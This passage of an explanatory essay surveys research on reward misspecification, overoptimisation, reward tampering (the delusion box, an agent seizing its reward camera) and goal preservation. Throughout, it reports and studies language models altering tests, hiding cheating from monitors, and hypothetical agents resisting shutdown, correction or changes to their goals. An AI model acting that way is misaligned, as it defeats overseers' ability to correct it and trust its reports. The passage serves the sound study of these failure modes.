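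One reader replied that human feedback would deal with Byrnes's cruder examples. While the agent was still forming its values, it would be too weak to force people to give good ratings, and trying to would earn it bad ones. The reader thought it more likely that the agent's value function would learn some complicated stand-in for the reward, which would fail in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answered that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program can try sacrifices in millions of harmless games, while an agent that tried to coerce people might be caught the first time. However, an agent that could predict people well might not need that trial and error.

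Another reader argued that reward hacking would hold back capability as well as safety. AlphaZero became superhuman in a game whose rules it couldn't cheat, but an agent rewarded for research might learn to write papers that only look good and code that passes tests but doesn't work. Developers would therefore have to solve much of the problem before such agents could become very powerful. Byrnes thinks developers could easily get around this in the short term by having a person press a reward button only after confirming the result, for example that the money an agent has earned is in the bank.

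The reader objected that human checking is slow and expensive. Byrnes replied that people need to check only the final result. But he accepted that the method would not work for AI safety research, because wrong arguments can convince people. He also accepted that it fails altogether once the agent can seize the button. Both agreed that securing the button could at least delay trouble.

A third reader suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver would expect developers to find and fix such faults before agents became dangerous. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for some time, until agents can foresee the correction and plan around it, including by protecting their present goals. He adds that nobody knows whether a safe reward function exists, although he thinks one probably does.

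A reader also questioned whether developers could edit a reward quickly enough as an agent's circumstances changed. Byrnes suggested that they might instead give AI systems human-like social and moral drives and accept the values these systems arrive at, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. The reader replied that later generations have so far been able to correct earlier mistakes, but AI could soon make some mistakes permanent.

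As a partial remedy, Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to gain control over people, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. EvoRS works on an even shorter timescale. The current scoring system rewards each response, so training doesn't favor a response for making later versions of that system give higher scores. The EvoRS results therefore can't show whether an adaptable reward would stay reliable with an agent that plans months ahead.

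## How more capable agents exploit, control or preserve their objectives

An agent that can plan months ahead may find ways to earn reward that its designer never thought of. It might also gain control of the device that delivers the reward, or resist attempts to change its objective. Agents have exploited flawed rewards in many experiments, but the arguments about control and resistance rely mostly on mathematics and thought experiments.

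### When greater ability lowers the true reward

Designers often reward a proxy because they can't easily measure what they want. A proxy that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this by training agents on each of nine proxies and then scoring them on the true reward. The proxies covered four simulated settings, which were road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid.

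In one traffic test, the designers wanted short journeys but used average speed as the proxy reward. The policy controlled some cars joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a tenth is about to join them. If it merges and all ten slow to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 27, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

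The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as agents became more capable. In four of these cases it dropped suddenly at a particular network size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. In the outbreak simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals began to fill. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy did not include the political damage from restricting people who saw no sign of danger.

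Greater ability doesn't always do harm. In one Riverraid test, agents earned a proxy reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents also found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing a shot. The effect of greater ability therefore depends on whether the new strategies it makes possible raise both rewards or only the proxy. Checking that the two rewards usually rise together isn't enough, because they were strongly correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' tests and agents still found behaviour that raised only the proxy.

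### How far to optimise a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked their gold scores.

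They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives the same answers as the original with the same probabilities, and grows as the two differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and

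R(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. The constant α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula. The best of 16 answers then gains 0.99 points, the best of 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here. Past that point, the search increasingly finds answers that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

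Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

This result may differ from Pan and colleagues' because the two experiments varied different things. Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, after each had changed by the same amount from its starting point. Pan and colleagues let each agent optimise as well as it could, so a larger network could reach strategies that a smaller one never found. A more capable agent may be no worse than a weaker one at a given distance from its starting point and still do more damage because it moves farther from it.

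Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the true score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected true score of 4. Both proxy scores are too high on average, but choosing the answer with the higher one still raises the expected true score. For the true score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being larger among extreme answers.

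A proxy may reward something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as a weighted sum of real acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose acceptability has a weight of 0.6 and flattery, the spurious feature, has a weight of 0.4. A plain answer with an acceptability of 0.9 scores 0.54. A flattering answer with an acceptability of 0.5 scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so optimisation favours the worse answer.

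Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

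Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

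σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Suppose σ is 1 and p is 0.01. With 300,000 comparisons the gain can't exceed 4.2, and with 3 million it can't exceed 4.7, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 12%. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The model is very simple because it assumes a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. Even so, a scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with real reward models.

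The formula implies that a learner trained on human preferences can improve only so much from a fixed set of comparisons, however long it trains, and that each equal increase in this limit requires more additional data than the one before.

### Cheating in language models

By 2025, developers and outside evaluators had found reward hacking in the most capable language models of the time. When a model had to make a program pass its tests, it sometimes altered the tests or wrote code that recognised them, and left the program broken. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an agent that replaces a test with a line that always reports success. The EvoRS experiments showed that reward hacking also occurs in writing.

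Penalising cheating can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a penalty meant for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because it comes only when someone detects the lie. A weak agent that lies clumsily may still learn honesty from this penalty, since it nearly always gets caught, but a more capable agent can learn to lie without being detected.

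### The delusion box

In all these cases, the agent exploits errors in the reward mechanism but leaves the mechanism in place. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what would happen if an agent had a delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that alters the agent's observations in any way the agent specifies. They considered four idealised agents that differ only in what they try to maximise.

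A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it sets the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent that could earn an average of r per step without the box will use it once the agent thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is 67% for an agent that averages 0.5 and 91% for one that averages 0.9, because the second agent has less to gain.

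A goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when it observes that it has reached its goal, can use the box to produce that observation. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for correct predictions, can program the box to show a simple repeating pattern.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it considers eight worlds equally likely, all of which contain the box. An observation of the real environment might rule out four of them. If the agent programs the box to show a row of zeros, it will see zeros in all eight worlds and learn nothing. It therefore has a reason to leave the box alone.

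Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard objects that the arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs, and that knowledge-seeking is too specialised to cover the many jobs people might want done. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds the condition that the box must not be able to produce truly random observations. Otherwise it would be a noisy television, and an agent that valued unpredictable observations might watch it forever.

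Hibbard instead proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world rather than its observations. An agent that values a clean room then gains nothing by making its camera show one, because its model still contains the dirt. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger even if they can't manipulate their own senses.

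### Six premises about taking control of a reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its reward even if the designer measured the right thing. Cohen and Hutter explain why with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

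Everything the agent has experienced fits two explanations. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. If the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, its reward equals the number on the paper. This rules out the first explanation, and the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six premises, in roughly these terms:

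1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when uncertain, so it runs a test if the answer is worth more than the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation the designer intended.
4. Testing the explanations costs little compared with the reward at stake.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward, and it can find such a plan.
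6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four premises lead the agent to run the test with the paper or something like it. The last two lead it to act successfully on the result.

Cohen accepts that some agents would not satisfy all the premises. The third premise probably fails for a chess program, because "winning earns reward" is a far simpler explanation of its reward than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. The fourth fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, since a test would take up too much of that period. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second premise, but doubts that developers would build one by accident.

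One of the interviewers suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could conclude that reward equals what the camera sees except when the designer presses the "doesn't count" button. Enough such exceptions might make the unwanted explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether they do.

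The interviewers also asked whether other AI systems could stop an agent that tried to seize its reward. Cohen thinks the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for them too, and that they would have no reason to refuse. His answer depends on those systems also wanting control of their own rewards, so it doesn't apply to any system for which one of the first four premises fails.

A more basic objection is Turner's view that reward shapes an agent in training without becoming the agent's goal. Cohen replies that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it could tamper with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

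The second answer is weaker, because a chess program can earn maximum reward by trying only to win. Cohen says that describing the program as wanting to win is equivalent to saying it believes reward comes from winning. The disagreement is then about the third premise, specifically how strongly training would bias a capable agent towards the intended explanation, which the thought experiment can't determine.

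### Whether control of the reward ends development

If nothing could ever interfere with its reward, an agent that already had the maximum might have no reason to learn anything else. It could repeat the same action, like the robot that earns points for standing still.

Somebody might still switch off an agent that has a delusion box. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can change the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. It can watch for threats because it needs to falsify only its reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can't see threats while using the box.

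Cohen and Hutter expect an agent in control of its reward to keep gathering energy and other resources to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Some risk would always remain. Cutting the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million is still an improvement, and nothing in the agent's objective penalizes the effort. The insatiable logistic bandit is similar, since its reward has a maximum that the agent can approach forever without reaching. To protect itself against rarer dangers, Cohen and Hutter's agent might have to learn a great deal of astronomy and engineering.

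One interviewer objected that the agent could overwrite the part of its memory that stores the reward much more easily than it could take over the world. Cohen replied that doing only this would be a poor plan, because people would notice and shut the agent down, so the agent would also need to prevent that.

Self-protection can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe a possible world in which one action erases the agent's program for a single step. Once an agent that wants to survive considers this world likely enough, it will never try that action again, so it can't find out whether the danger has passed or never existed. Cohen similarly says that when an agent is nearly certain of its reward, trying something new becomes less attractive because it might go wrong. Such an agent would probably stop developing once its next experiment seemed riskier than the threat the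 experiment might remove.

How much an agent prepares for distant threats also depends on its discount factor. If the factor is 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to prepare. No experiment has tested these claims with an agent capable of securing its own reward. Even if the agent did keep acquiring abilities, it would use them to protect its reward signal, and any benefit to people would be incidental.

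### Why an agent might protect its goal

An agent that doesn't tamper with its reward may still resist a change of objective. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions, which score outcomes according to the system's goals. Suppose a robot values only chess and plays 100 games a day. If its owner made it value draughts equally, it would play 50 games of each. The robot would be just as satisfied after the change, but it now values only chess and foresees playing half as much, so it has a reason to refuse.

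Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives exceptions to agents' tendency to preserve their goals. A system running out of money might let an advertiser change its goals for payment, and one that had lost a war might accept a change that kept some of its original goals if the alternative was destruction. In both cases, the agent gives up part of its goals because it would otherwise achieve even less of them.

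Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the conclusion depends on how an agent evaluates the future. They describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would change its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. They compare three types of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time.
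- An ignorant agent judges them by its present utility function, but assumes that changing itself won't change how it acts.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how the change would affect its actions.

Suppose the agent now averages 0.5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so its expected return is 5. If it used the command, it would no longer care about chess and would average only 0.1 by the original measure. Each agent would compare its options as follows.

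| Agent | Keep the present utility function | Make every outcome score 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent is dangerous because it might accidentally change itself in a harmful way. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only changes itself into versions that also act optimally by its original utility function. This still allows changes such as making its code faster. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged.

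The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do, which no real agent does. It also doesn't cover tampering with observations. A realistic agent whose utility is the reward it receives could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that every move earned a reward of 1.

An agent that preserves its goal can still acquire new abilities. In this framework, ordinary learning isn't self-modification, and the chess robot has good reason to learn better openings. But goal preservation conflicts with objectives that are meant to change, including rewards that users tune. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist correction if its designers had made a mistake in its utility function. If the designers wanted it to keep learning what people value, it might modify itself to stop learning this, because otherwise its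 later versions would pursue something other than its present goal. It might also stop exploring if exploration lowered its expected utility.

An agent's learned values may also differ from its reward, and the agent might then protect those values. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but their value functions assign the plan a low value, so they never try it. Some people with an alcohol problem take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their reward function to match their values. Most of us approve of that, but a designer who relied on reward to steer an agent would lose control if the agent did the same.

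### When a better model of the world leaves the goal undefined

An agent may be willing to keep its goal but no longer know what the goal means after its model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms may no longer appear as distinct objects, which would leave the definition with nothing to refer to. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains, so de Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

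In his worked example, the agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. Its utility function gives scores to the original four positions, none of which exactly matches any of the five.

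De Blanc's solution is to translate each new position into the old ones. An algorithm searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as accurately as possible, what the other says about movements and observations. It matched the new positions to the old ones like this:

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
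| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal was position 4, so the agent should now stand at position 5. That seems correct, because position 5 is still the right-hand end. But if the goal had been old position 3, new position 4 would score 1 and new position 3 about 0.5. The old utility function doesn't record why the designer chose old position 3. If they chose it because it was one step from the right-hand end, new position 4 is the right answer, but if they chose it because it was two steps from the left-hand end, the agent should stand at new position 3.

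De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the algorithm found several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because a realistic agent judges changes by its present utility function, which is undefined for the new states.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of observations, since the agent's camera and reward channel stay the same when its model improves. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might then manipulate the signal, as the delusion box allows. Hibbard proposes defining the utility function on a model of the world instead. This resists the delusion box, but the function may stop making sense when the agent finds a better model, which is especially likely if the agent keeps learning about the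 world.

People seem to cope when their understanding of the world changes. For example, they still wanted warm houses after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values, partly because an agent that serves human values would have to do the same.

### Too much training or too little

If reward is only a proxy, designers have to decide how closely an agent's desires should match it. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes this as a choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting. He considers a future agent that learns in a brain-like way, with a reward function that gradually shapes what the agent wants.

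If training continues to shape the agent's desires, they fit the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes. An agent whose reward depends on human feedback might realize it could kidnap people's families to force them to give good ratings. If training stops early, the agent may never learn to want this, but its desires will depend on what it experienced before then.

Suppose two identical household robots earn reward when people thank them. One spends its first month with a family that thanks it for cleaning, and the other with a family that thanks it for compliments. If the designer then stops updating the robots' desires, one may want clean rooms and the other may want to flatter people, although both had the same reward function. With more training in more homes, both might have learned to seek thanks in general, including by deceiving people.

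An agent with frozen desires also has to apply them to things it had not encountered when they formed. The robot that wants clean rooms may have to decide whether a workshop full of useful sawdust counts as dirty. This resembles an ontological crisis, because the agent has to extend old concepts to a world it now understands differently.

Gao and colleagues' experiments partly support stopping early, because the gold score rose and then fell, and stopping at the peak would have given the best result. A penalty on divergence from the original policy worked much like early stopping and gave no measurable improvement over it. But the researchers could find the peak only because they had the gold score. Designers without a reliable measure of what they want don't know when to stop. If they had one, they could reward it directly, unless it was too expensive to use often.

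Byrnes thinks that freezing all desires at a fixed time is too crude. Blocking only certain kinds of update in certain situations might help with reward hacking, but he has no full solution. He also suggests making rewards depend on the agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour. A person who harms someone may feel bad even if nobody finds out, and Byrnes believes that the brain's reward system produces such feelings by detecting what the person is thinking about. But if an agent's reward depends only on what others can see, every undetected theft teaches it that stealing works.

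A thought detector would also be a proxy, and a capable agent might learn to think in ways the detector misses. OpenAI found that a penalised model stopped mentioning its cheating, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, although written reasoning may be easier to disguise than a network's internal activity.

Readers of Byrnes's posts questioned how far the comparison with people holds. One asked why anyone should believe that the brain uses reinforcement learning, and Byrnes agreed that this is controversial and depends on how broadly the term is defined. Another argued that language models learn most of their possible behaviours from text and that reinforcement learning mainly selects among them. If so, errors in the reward may affect a language model's desires less than they affect the desires of an agent that starts from nothing. That reader still expected reinforcement learning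 to play a growing part in training language models, which would make the choice between too much and too little shaping more important for them too.
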